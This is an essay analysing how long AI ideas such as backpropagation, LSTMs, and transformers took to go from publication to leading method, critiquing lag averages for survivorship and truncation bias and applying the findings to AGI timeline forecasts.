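One way to guess how long a new idea will take is to average the lags of earlier successes. In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross did this for six famous AI advances in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* and got about 18 years. The data each system used was on average less than three years old, and he suggested that a lack of data had been the main limit on AI progress.

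### Wissner-Gross's six advances

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Newspaper articles read aloud, and other texts | 3 |
| 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005, Google translates Arabic and Chinese | Statistical translation | 17 | Text from Google's web and news pages | 0 |
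| 2011, IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| 2014, Google's GoogLeNet recognizes objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015, DeepMind's Atari player | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

(A hidden Markov model works out a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from signals that depend on it. NegaScout is a fast way of searching through possible moves.)

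If a method has been in print for 18 years and the data for less than three, the data seems more likely to have triggered the breakthrough. Wissner-Gross offered this as a hypothesis. He thought the algorithms behind future breakthroughs might already have been published, and that focusing on datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster. He wrote that with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough within a few years to pass standardized exams, or even the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation.

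Language models were passing standardized exams by 2023, and they needed huge amounts of text to do it. But they were transformers, which nobody had described when Wissner-Gross wrote. An LSTM might eventually have passed them too, though the rough extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues suggests it would have needed hundreds of times more compute.

### An average of debatable dates

Six advances are a small sample, and Wissner-Gross chose both the advances and the key algorithm for each. Watson's engineers, for example, combined more than 100 techniques. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) mention NegaScout as one of several ideas they took from earlier chess programs. Deep Blue's search grew out of new software they had written for a predecessor, which began playing in public in 1991. Counting from 1991 cuts Deep Blue's lag from 14 years to 6.

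Changing just two of the six start dates moves the average a long way.

| Start dates | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross's own | 18.2 years |
| 1991 for Deep Blue's search and 2012 for GoogLeNet, counting from AlexNet's version of the convolutional network | 13.0 years |
| 1980 for GoogLeNet, counting from Fukushima's neocognitron, and 1959 for the Atari player, counting from Samuel's checkers program | 25.2 years |

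The lags also rise almost steadily with the date of the advance, from 10 years in 1994 to 23 in 2015. The algorithms' dates are a simpler explanation for this than ideas taking longer to become useful. All six algorithms date from between 1983 and 1992, while the advances are spread over 21 years, so a later advance almost automatically has a longer lag. An advance in 2025 that used a method from 1988 would have a lag of 37 years. The 18-year average therefore depends heavily on when Wissner-Gross did the calculation.

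Medicine also has a famous average, that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. The match with the 17 years between *Perceptrons* and the *Nature* paper is a coincidence. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three estimates of 17 years measured different parts of the process. One estimate came from adding up stages from separate studies, and one of those stages took anywhere from 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues suggest that the estimates may agree because citation indexes, other records and people's memories do not go back far enough to reveal longer delays.

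The choice of end date matters just as much for recent AI research. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) reports that papers on topics such as fairness and privacy took more than eight years on average to reach a patent, but only one year to reach a public code repository.

### Whether datasets were the limit

Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. He traced each algorithm back to an early version, and described most of the systems as using a "variant" of it. But he dated Watson's documents from their latest update, although some of the collections were much older. The Atari games were roughly three decades old by 2015, and only the software that let researchers test programs on them was new. If he had also dated algorithms by their latest version, most would have been almost new.

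Data can also be recent because a method created demand for it. Google collected more than a trillion words and word fragments in the year of its translation advance because its statistical method could learn from them. A translator built on hand-written rules would have had little use for so much text. ImageNet better supports Wissner-Gross's argument, since Li did not build it with neural networks in mind.

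Deep Blue is a bad example for him. It lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. It had a database of grandmaster games both times, so gaining that data can't explain why it won the second match. Campbell and colleagues report that between the matches they more than doubled the number of chess chips and redesigned the part that judged positions, increasing its features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000.

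A fairer test is to keep the data fixed and change the method. On the ImageNet competition data, AlexNet did far better in 2012 than support vector machines had in the two years before. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet then fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every 15 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, based on a hundred vision models, estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The two estimates differ considerably, but both show large gains from new methods on one dataset.

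Jack Morris proposed a stronger version of the dataset hypothesis in the Freethink article. He links each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data: AlexNet to ImageNet, transformers to the web, chatbots to human ratings, and reasoning models to verifiers. He expects the next breakthrough to come from another new source, such as online video or robots.

His best evidence is a project that spent about a year adjusting a non-transformer language model until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He takes this to mean that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. But a match between two good designs doesn't show that every design is as good. LSTMs, for example, needed far more compute than transformers to do equally well on the same web text.

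The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros offers more evidence that data matters, pointing out in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* that three different face recognition algorithms did about equally well in the late 1990s. Patel and Han found that better data had helped recent language models more than better designs had. These results make it likely that data explains much of the progress between big changes of method. They are weaker evidence about the big changes themselves, and the three-year average adds little because of how Wissner-Gross dated the data.

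### Nine cases side by side

The table puts together the dates from the earlier sections. The last column gives the years from first statement to first lead.

| Idea | First stated | First shown to work | First ahead of its rivals | In wide use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | 1959 | 1959 | 2013, across several games | After 2015, among researchers training game-playing programs | 54 |
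| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 2012 | 2013 to 2014, in computer vision research | 42 |
| Convolutional network | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 to 2014, in computer vision research | 32 |
| Cyc | 1985 | By 1995 | Not yet | Not yet | None |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1991 | 2017 | 2024 to 2026, in large open language models | 26 |
| Policy gradients | 1992 | By 1992 | 2022 | From late 2022, in chatbots | 30 |
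| LSTM | 1997 | 1997 | 2013 | 2015 to 2016, in Google's services | 16 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 | 2021 | 2022, in image generators | 6 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | By 2019 in language research; late 2022 in ChatGPT | 0 |

The eight ideas that succeeded have an average lag of about 26 years, eight years more than Wissner-Gross's average. But several of the dates have reasonable alternatives, and using them reduces the average to 12 years. These alternatives treat the 1995 cheque-reading test as the first lead for backpropagation and the convolutional network, and the 2009 handwriting competitions as the first lead for the LSTM. They also time value learning from Sutton's 1988 account to TD-Gammon in 1992, and mixture of experts from the computation-saving designs of 2013.

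The average is a poor guide to any single idea, whichever dates one prefers. With the dates in the table, only mixture of experts and policy gradients have lags within five years of the 26-year average. The cases also overlap, since two of them end with AlexNet and nearly all the others relied on backpropagation.

The eight lags in the table add up to 206 years, and 181 of those came after someone had shown the idea working. Six of the eight ideas worked in some small way when they were published or very soon after. So a successful demonstration was not a sign that an idea was about to overtake its rivals.

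### Counting the failures

The average leaves out Cyc because it has not taken the lead. If it did so in 2026, its lag would be 41 years, but it may never do so. Leaving out such cases produces survivorship bias, and one failure in a table of nine is far too few to correct for it, because most published ideas never become famous enough for anyone to write their history.

Suppose, for example, that ten ideas appear in the same year. One succeeds after 10 years, another after 20, and the other eight never do. The average lag for the two that succeed is 15 years. But someone who picks one of the ten at random at the start and expects results in about 15 years has an 80% chance of picking one that never succeeds.

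To avoid the bias, researchers have to list promising ideas when they first appear and then follow all of them. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a medical study that did this. It started with 101 articles, published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers clearly promised a major new treatment or way to prevent disease.

| Stage reached | Number of the 101 |
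|---|---|
| Tested in a randomized trial by 2003 | 27 |
| At least one trial with a positive result | 19 |
| In licensed clinical use by 2006 | 5 |
| In wide clinical use by 2006 | 1 |

*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in people. That median leaves out discoveries that never got that far, so it doesn't help predict which discoveries will reach that stage.

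The success rate for AI ideas could be higher or lower than in medicine. A new training method does not have to be medically safe, and researchers can easily try it again on a faster computer. But a forecast about a particular idea still needs a probability that the idea will ever work, which an average of past lags can't provide.

### Why recent lags look short

As of 2026, an idea from 2017 can have a measured lag of at most nine years. If it takes 20 years to become useful, it will not appear in a table of successes until 2037. This effect, called right truncation, can make lags seem to shrink even when they have not.

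Suppose that researchers publish four good ideas every ten years, and that the four always take 5, 15, 25 and 35 years to succeed. The true average is always 20 years. But someone who collects the successes in 2026 will see this:

| Year of publication | Longest lag possible by 2026 | Lags that have ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 39 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
| 1997 | 29 | 5, 15, 25 | 15 |
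| 2007 | 19 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| 2017 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The average seems to have fallen by three quarters in 30 years.

Epidemiologists face this problem early in an outbreak, when the people who take longest to fall ill have not fallen ill yet. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, give an example from early 2020. The average time from infection with COVID-19 to the first symptoms was estimated at 3.49 days without a correction for these missing cases, known as right truncation, and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected estimate implied that ten days of quarantine would cover 99% of cases, but the corrected estimate implied that it would take 14. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* adds that the bias can be negligible for an outbreak as a whole but can still distort trends over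 time, because it affects recent cases most.

The nine cases have the same weakness. The average lag falls from 43 years for the three successful ideas from before 1990 to 24 for the three from the 1990s and 3 for the two since 2015, but the newest ideas have had little time to show a long lag. By 2026, diffusion models could not have shown a lag above 11 years, or the transformer one above 9.

A partial remedy is to count how many ideas from each period took the lead within nine years, since all of them have had that long. None of the seven older ideas did, including Cyc, while both recent ones did. But this comparison is also unfair. An idea from 2016 that will be very important in 2040 is probably still obscure, so it is missing from the table, where it would count against the recent group. The older group leaves out ideas that succeeded quickly but were later replaced. Support vector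 machines, for example, took less than a decade in the 1990s to match the best neural networks on handwritten digits, so short lags are not new.

Looking back from recent breakthroughs, as Wissner-Gross did, introduces another bias when the number of ideas is growing. Suppose researchers published 10 ideas in 2000 and 100 in 2015, and that in each group a tenth succeed after 10 years and another tenth after 25. In 2025, one idea from 2000 and ten from 2015 succeed. Their average lag is about 11 years, although the true average for each group is 17.5. Charniga and colleagues call the equivalent problem in epidemics dynamical bias. AI publishing has grown enormously, so the breakthroughs of the 2020s would tend to rest on recent papers even if ideas matured no faster than before.

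### Evidence of real shortening

Some evidence of faster change survives these objections, though it concerns products more than ideas. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, used more than 108,000 papers to track scientists' use of 62 language models. Use of a typical model rose after its release, peaked and then declined. The time to peak was 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and 1.5 years for those released in 2023. Each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak.

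Right truncation probably exaggerates this shortening, because the data end in 2025 and the calculation leaves out models whose use was still rising. But 57 of the 62 models had peaked, and the result held when Trišović required a minimum model age, so at least part of the shortening is probably real. However, all 62 models are transformers. The study shows scientists switching more quickly from one version of an idea to the next, but it gives little evidence about how long the next idea will take to mature.

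In research on how people use computers, by contrast, the delay between papers and the patents that cite them has been getting longer, according to *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023). Researchers have often moved on to other topics by the time industry takes an interest. Part of the increase may come from the field's age, since early patents had no old papers to cite. Wissner-Gross's lags grew for a similar reason, because his algorithms all came from the same few years. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every delay in technology is shrinking.

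The case for shorter lags for AI ideas rests mainly on the transformer and diffusion models. They show that an idea can now become a leading method within a few years of publication, but two examples are too few to tell how often that happens.

### The wait before an idea

All these lags are measured from the publication of an idea, but the idea may have been possible long before. In 2026 the writer Brian Potter tried to measure that earlier wait. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to judge whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and it judged that most could not have.

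*Ideas Behind Their Time*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on the study, gives the aeroplane as an example. Powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power, and such engines appeared around 1880. That makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date, roughly 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. The post describes the overall result as reassuring, since most useful technologies seem to arrive fairly soon after they become possible.

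That result depends on a language model's estimates, which may be pulled towards the real dates because the model already has information about when each invention appeared. The estimates could also be too early if the model left out some material or tool that an inventor would have needed. Potter published his prompt and Claude's full answer for each invention, so specialists can check the ones they know.

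His question is still a useful addition, because a delay can come before an idea is fully described as well as after. The mathematics for backpropagation was within reach by about 1960. On that view, it took about ten years for someone to describe the method in full, and another 42 for it to become the leading approach.

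## What the ideas were waiting for

A long lag can mean that researchers lacked fast enough computers or a technique needed to make the idea work. It can also mean that they had both but did not believe in the idea or could not find funding. Sometimes the right chip existed only because another industry wanted it. The cause of a lag matters to forecasters because the price of computation has fallen fairly steadily for decades, but nobody can predict when someone will find a missing technique or change their mind.

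### The main cause in each case

| Idea | Period | What probably mattered most | What else held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 to 1986 | The people who needed it had not heard of it or did not believe in it | Slow computers |
| Backpropagation in convolutional networks | 1989 to 2012 | Too little compute and data | Overfitting, badly chosen curves, disbelief |
| Value learning | 1992 to 2013 | Disbelief after failures outside backgammon | Slow computers, unstable training |
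| Policy gradients | 1992 to 2022 | No language model good enough to learn from rewards | No reward based on human ratings |
| LSTM | 1997 to 2013 | Too little compute | No way to clear the memory cell until 2000 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 to 2017 | Too little compute and data | No good way to skip most of the experts |
| Diffusion models | 2015 to 2021 | A missing technique | A weaker basic network |
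| Transformer | 2017 to 2022 (to reach the public) | Reluctance to pay for very large models | No training on human ratings |
| Cyc | 1985 to the present | Probably a mistaken premise | Too few people to write rules |

Historians disagree most about what held back backpropagation. For the years before 1986, Liu blames bad luck and fixed ideas about neurons, while Olazaran stresses how symbolic AI's supporters won the argument over *Perceptrons*. Minsky said the computers were too slow. For the years after 1986, Krizhevsky and his colleagues give most credit to data, and Hwang to chips.

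These disputes are hard to settle partly because a missing technique and a lack of compute can be the same problem. A better technique lets a slower computer do the same job. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 translation model. If computers double in speed every two years, faster hardware alone would take about 12 years to make up that difference.

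### Gwern's argument

The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, offers one explanation for why a lack of compute, techniques and belief so often occurred together. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.) The argument goes like this:

1. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get the best results by building their own knowledge of the task into a program. General methods, which have to learn nearly everything from data, do worst.
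2. A general method might gain far more from extra compute, but nobody can afford to demonstrate this, so appeals to future computers sound like wishful thinking.
3. Funders and researchers choose the rival methods, and few people work on the general one.
4. The general method needs particular techniques to succeed, and people can find them only by running many experiments that fail. Nobody will pay for those experiments without an impressive result, and nobody can get an impressive result without the experiments.
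5. Computers become cheaper, but hardly anyone checks what the neglected method could now do.
6. Eventually one graphics chip is enough for experiments, so a researcher with almost no funding can afford to fail repeatedly. Someone finds the techniques, and progress looks sudden because years of cheaper compute had gone unused.

On this view, making the discoveries earlier would have achieved little. If Minsky had not pointed out the perceptron's limits, someone else would have. Using convolutions in the 1970s would have sped up progress only slightly. Even backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because there would have been little to train with it.

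The last claim is true of practical uses. If Schmidhuber is right about how fast computation became cheaper, the zip-code reader that took three days to train in 1989 would have taken more than eight years on a 1970 machine of the same price. Computers in the 1950s were even slower.

The claim is weaker for research. A small network for XOR needs very little computation, and a convincing demonstration in the 1960s might have kept people like Widrow in the field. They could then have spent the 1970s and 1980s looking for better curves and starting weights. Karpathy's replication suggests that these would have helped even with the data of 1989.

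The evidence for the first step is mixed as well. On handwritten digits, LeNet-5's image-specific design gave it a large lead over ordinary networks. But a standard support vector machine came fairly close without one, so a general method could do well at small scale. The second step has better support, since Gundlach and his colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

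### Could a 1990s supercomputer have trained AlexNet?

Gwern also claims that, with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on supercomputers years before gaming chips were fast enough. This is easy to check for AlexNet.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and passes gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the speed of the two gaming cards by the training time, and assuming the cards ran at one-third of capacity, gives about 5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aims for such estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

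TOP500 (1994), a ranking of the world's fastest computers, gives measured speeds for the first three machines below. In December 1996, the fourth machine, ASCI Red, first ran at the speed shown. Dividing 4.7 × 10¹⁷ by each speed gives the training time in seconds, and dividing that by 86,400 gives days.

| Computer | Billion operations per second | Days at full measured speed | Days at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
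| CM-5, Los Alamos | 59.7 | 91 | 911 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel, Japan | 124 | 44 | 439 |
| Intel Paragon, Sandia | 143.4 | 38 | 379 |
| ASCI Red, Sandia | 1,060 | 5 | 51 |

The 10% column is probably closer to what a research team would have achieved. The measured speeds come from a test that solves large sets of equations, which suits these machines well, and the software for training neural networks on them would have been new.

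So the Paragon, the fastest computer of June 1994, could have trained one AlexNet in between five weeks and a year. By the end of 1996, ASCI Red could match the speed that Krizhevsky's two gaming cards probably reached in practice, about a trillion operations per second. With the methods of 2019, which needed 44 times less compute, the Paragon could have finished the training in 21 hours at full speed, or about nine days at 10%.

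The same calculation gives very different results for other systems. The next table uses the Paragon's speed, OpenAI's estimates for the Atari player and Google's LSTM translator, and the GPT-3 figure from the section on language models.

| System | Training FLOP | Time at full measured speed | Time at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player (2013), one game | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 hours | 45 hours |
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 38 days | 1 year |
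| Google's LSTM translator (2016) | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 1,500 years | 15,000 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 66,000 years | 660,000 years |

The translator's figure is especially rough because OpenAI had to guess how much extra training the production version received. Even if the figure is ten times too high, nobody could have built that system in the 1990s. The Atari player needed so little compute that a shortage can't fully explain the wait until 2013, although its figure excludes the compute used to run the games. A researcher with only a 1997 workstation would still have needed about nine months per game.

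### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is data. ImageNet depended on photographs from the web and workers from an online marketplace, and neither source was available in 1994. Storage would also have been a problem, because 1.2 million uncompressed colour images at 256 by 256 pixels take up about 240 gigabytes, an enormous amount at the time.

Software is another difference. Krizhevsky had to split his network between two graphics cards, while the Paragon had 3,680 processors. The Paragon's operating system worked poorly with that many, according to TOP500, and engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, moved their own system onto the machine.

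The calculation also covers only one successful run, by someone who already knew what to do. A hundred full-size attempts at 10% speed would have taken the Paragon more than a century, and ASCI Red 14 years. This is the strongest support for the fourth step in gwern's argument. But most experiments don't have to be full-size, and AlexNet's inventors tested ReLUs on small photographs. A run with a hundredth of AlexNet's compute would have taken the Paragon about four days at 10% speed, so a team with the machine to itself could have done more than 90 a year. No such team existed, though, and these computers were needed for other work, which for ASCI Red was mainly helping to maintain the American nuclear arsenal.

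In *Nature of progress in deep learning*, Karpathy asked what could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier and found it hard to name any single thing. He gave much of the credit to thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks bigger, and to the people behind Google's image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. None of them was trying to build AlexNet. His answer suggests that a large grant to one neural network laboratory would not have been enough to produce AlexNet a decade sooner.

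### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, puts more weight on hardware and software choices. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and programming tools, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

In her account, neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Their main operation, multiplying matrices, consists of many simple calculations that can happen at once. Ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and repeatedly fetched data from memory through a narrow channel. Researchers were already arguing for parallel machines in the early 1980s. But ordinary processors improved so reliably that chip makers had little reason to risk developing anything else, especially as a new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop.

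Most of the specialized AI machines that companies and governments built were designed for logic programming, the style of symbolic AI. A few chips for neural networks appeared in the 1990s, but they had too few buyers to survive. Most AI students also had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that were good for logic but clumsy for neural networks. Hooker therefore calls the arrival of the GPU a fluke. She notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

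She goes too far in saying that it wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. LeCun's team did so for its cheque reader, and Google did so with 16,000 cores, at great expense. Parallel machines that could have trained neural networks also existed well before anyone used GPUs for the purpose. The CM-5 and the Paragon, two supercomputers of 1994, each had more than 1,000 processors, and the test used to rank them relies heavily on matrix arithmetic. The games industry provided a parallel machine that a graduate student could afford.

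It is also hard to tell which ideas lost only because they didn't suit the hardware. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether it would have won on a chip designed for it, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about diffusion models for text, which may lose out because companies now design chips for transformers.

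Researchers can do more than wait for chip makers, however. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which also gives companies a reason to build it. Researchers have usually designed their ideas around existing chips instead, as the transformer's inventors did.

### Would earlier funding have helped?

Hooker wants governments and companies to keep funding hardware that has no immediate commercial use, because new chip materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. A similar policy in the 1990s might have given neural network researchers time on large parallel machines, or funded work on their specialized chips long enough to improve them.

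The history of compute gives some support to this view. OpenAI found that the compute behind well-known results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, then about every 3.4 months. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero it rose 300,000-fold. That is about 18 doublings, which would have taken 36 years at the old rate but took about five. Most of the increase came from paying for more chips and using them at once, since chips themselves improved much more slowly. Researchers before 2012 had therefore probably been using much less compute than money could buy.

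Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, gave a similar explanation in an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He said that the ideas were all there, but that data, compute and then "conviction" were missing. By conviction he meant the belief that existing ideas would work with enough data and compute. He was one of the few who had this belief, so he may be flattering himself, but the growth in spending after 2012 is consistent with his account.

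More ordinary research funding might not have changed much, though, since cutting it seems to have made little difference. OpenAI also found that AI winters, the periods when interest and funding fell, had little effect on the compute used in leading results, although its estimates for these older systems are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. To make the ideas useful sooner, someone would have had to concentrate an unusual amount of money on a few large experiments and on collecting data, without much evidence that it would pay off.

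With that kind of commitment, a result like AlexNet's might have come five or even ten years earlier. Computers were fast enough by the late 1990s, but the web did not have enough photographs until some years later. But gwern is right that such a result was very unlikely in the 1970s, whatever the funding.

### When a late invention is surprising

In the Roots of Progress essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, suggests a way to judge such delays. An invention has to be technically possible, which may depend on scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing methods. It also needs buyers who will pay what it costs. Finally, it has to be powerful and reliable enough for practical use, so a prototype is not enough.

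Crawford starts counting the years only when both conditions hold. He still expects a delay, since someone has to have the idea, find time and money for it, and work through failures. He considers a delay of many years normal for a recent invention and several decades normal for one from the 18th or 19th century. For example, he is not surprised that it took more than a decade to turn Fleming's discovery of penicillin into a drug.

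Applied to AI, this test removes most of the long lags. The table starts the count when the last major requirement became available.

| Case | First stated | Last major requirement | First lead | Years from requirement to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, in AlexNet | 1970 | 2009, ImageNet | 2012 | 3 |
| Q-learning, in the Atari player | 1989 | 2006, software for general calculations on GPUs | 2013 | 7 |
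| Policy gradients, in InstructGPT | 1992 | 2020, GPT-3 | 2022 | 2 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2017, the transformer's attention layers | 2021 | 4 |

None of these delays is surprising by Crawford's standard. But identifying the last requirement takes hindsight, and it is tempting to pick whatever appeared shortly before the success. One of Crawford's readers objected that his model can't be proved wrong because it can explain any delay. Crawford wrote that he could not immediately think of a delay it failed to explain.

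Some delays do come from inattention. *Timing Technology* quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, as saying that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but "nobody was paying attention". As the inventor, Luckey has an obvious reason to say this, but even if he is right, the delay was only a few years.

The method behind AlexNet existed long before people could use it to recognize varied photographs. About 39 of the 42 years between Linnainmaa's thesis and AlexNet passed before ImageNet was available. A determined funder might have shortened that period by building the dataset sooner, but for most of it the method could not have recognized such photographs at any realistic price. The Atari player is the best counterexample. Q-learning, convolutional networks and experience replay were all in print by 1992, and in 1994 a supercomputer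 running at a tenth of its speed could have trained the network for one game in about two days. People could have used that idea almost 20 years earlier if anyone with such a computer had wanted to train a network to play Atari games.

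## If AGI needs a new idea, how long would it take?

Language models are still improving quickly, and some forecasters expect them to become AGI without any fundamental change. Others think AGI needs a new idea first. LeCun, whose networks read cheques in the 1990s, expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models. Gary Marcus, who wrote the last defence of Cyc with Lenat, expects it to combine deep learning with other methods. If either is right, a forecast has to cover up to three waits: until someone states the missing idea, until it outperforms rival approaches, and until it comes into wide use. People who disagree about the total time are often estimating different waits.

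### The case for a long wait

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if one step proves very hard. A gold rush often follows, with a major variation on the idea every six months or so. Software then typically takes another 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. On this schedule, a new idea from 2026 would reach a solid demonstration between 2036 and 2046, and wide use in 2056 at the earliest.

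Brooks traces neural networks from a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, through Widrow's work in 1960, to AlexNet in 2012 and today's language models. He calls this sixty years of research, but that period covers several ideas, so we can infer little from it about how long any one of them took to become useful.

Brooks's examples of slow adoption are better. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and commercial versions followed 15 years later. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. In 1987 Brooks heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2026 Waymo, which he considers the clear American leader in self-driving cars, had permission to run about 4,000 of them in San Francisco.

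When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks accused him of making the usual mistake of thinking that this time is different. Brooks offered little argument for this, and chatbots have spread much faster than his rule for software allows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in their daily lives little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The rule may be more accurate where a business has to reorganize its work around the software. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, equipment and money to do that.

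The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that if overcoming the limits of current AI required a major conceptual breakthrough, "it could take many years". It gave two main reasons. Small experiments can miss an improvement that depends on scale, and engineers have to adapt a new algorithm to existing chips, software and working habits. It added that breakthroughs are too rare to forecast by extending past trends.

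The corresponding section of the 2026 edition does not repeat the warning, though it still lists a lack of breakthroughs as one way progress could stall. In its scenario of continued rapid progress, developers overcome weaknesses such as the inability to keep learning after training by 2030, whether by extending current methods or finding new ones. The experts reached little agreement on which scenario was most likely, so the change is better read as a sign of greater uncertainty than of greater optimism.

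Yarrow Bouchard makes the most confident case for a long wait in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, using a strict definition that requires AGI to learn from as few examples as people do and be at least as reliable, adaptable and creative. Bouchard spends most of the post arguing that language models will not reach AGI, and ends by claiming that even if someone discovered the right paradigm soon, it would be extremely unlikely to go from conception to working AGI within seven years.

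In the discussion that followed, Bouchard supported this with two historical examples. Backpropagation dates from 1970, 41 years before AlexNet (42, counting to the 2012 competition). The 1943 model of the neuron came 73 years before AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

### Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the opposite case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how big the change would have to be. His list of landmarks on the way to current language models is:

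- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: networks with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and language models
- 2022: training on human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: models that reason step by step before answering

He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. The missing advance would then be about as big as the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote, or at most as big as deep learning, which was sixteen.

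To estimate how soon a new idea might come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted x years will last about x more. Applying it to the time since the last comparable advance would put the next one like the transformer another nine years away, and the next one like deep learning another sixteen. He adds that there is a 25% chance of the first within three years and a 25% chance of the second within five.

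He does not show how he got the 25% figures, but they follow if the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. In that case at least three quarters of it has passed, so the time left is at most a third of the time so far. A third of nine years is three, and a third of sixteen is a little over five.

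The same reasoning works for any length of time. If x years have passed, we will wait more than y further years only if those x years make up less than x/(x + y) of the whole gap. Since every position in the gap is equally likely,

chance of waiting more than y further years = x / (x + y)

Setting y equal to x gives 50%, which is the usual form of Lindy's law. The table applies the formula to four entries on Alexander's list, as of 2026.

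| Last advance of the size needed | Years since | 25% chance by then | 50% chance by then | 75% chance by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

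Alexander uses the 25% column to argue that we should worry about AGI now even if it needs a new paradigm. That conclusion is sound if one accepts the rows of his table, because a 25% chance of something so important within five years is worth preparing for. But the same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and more than 48 years for another like deep learning.

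The estimate depends more on the choice of row than on anything in the formula. The expected wait is within a couple of years if AGI needs only another change like step-by-step reasoning, but a lifetime if the field took a wrong turn before 1967. Alexander's argument from the brain is a reason to rule out the last row, though a brain learns from far fewer examples than a language model, so it may not learn in the same way.

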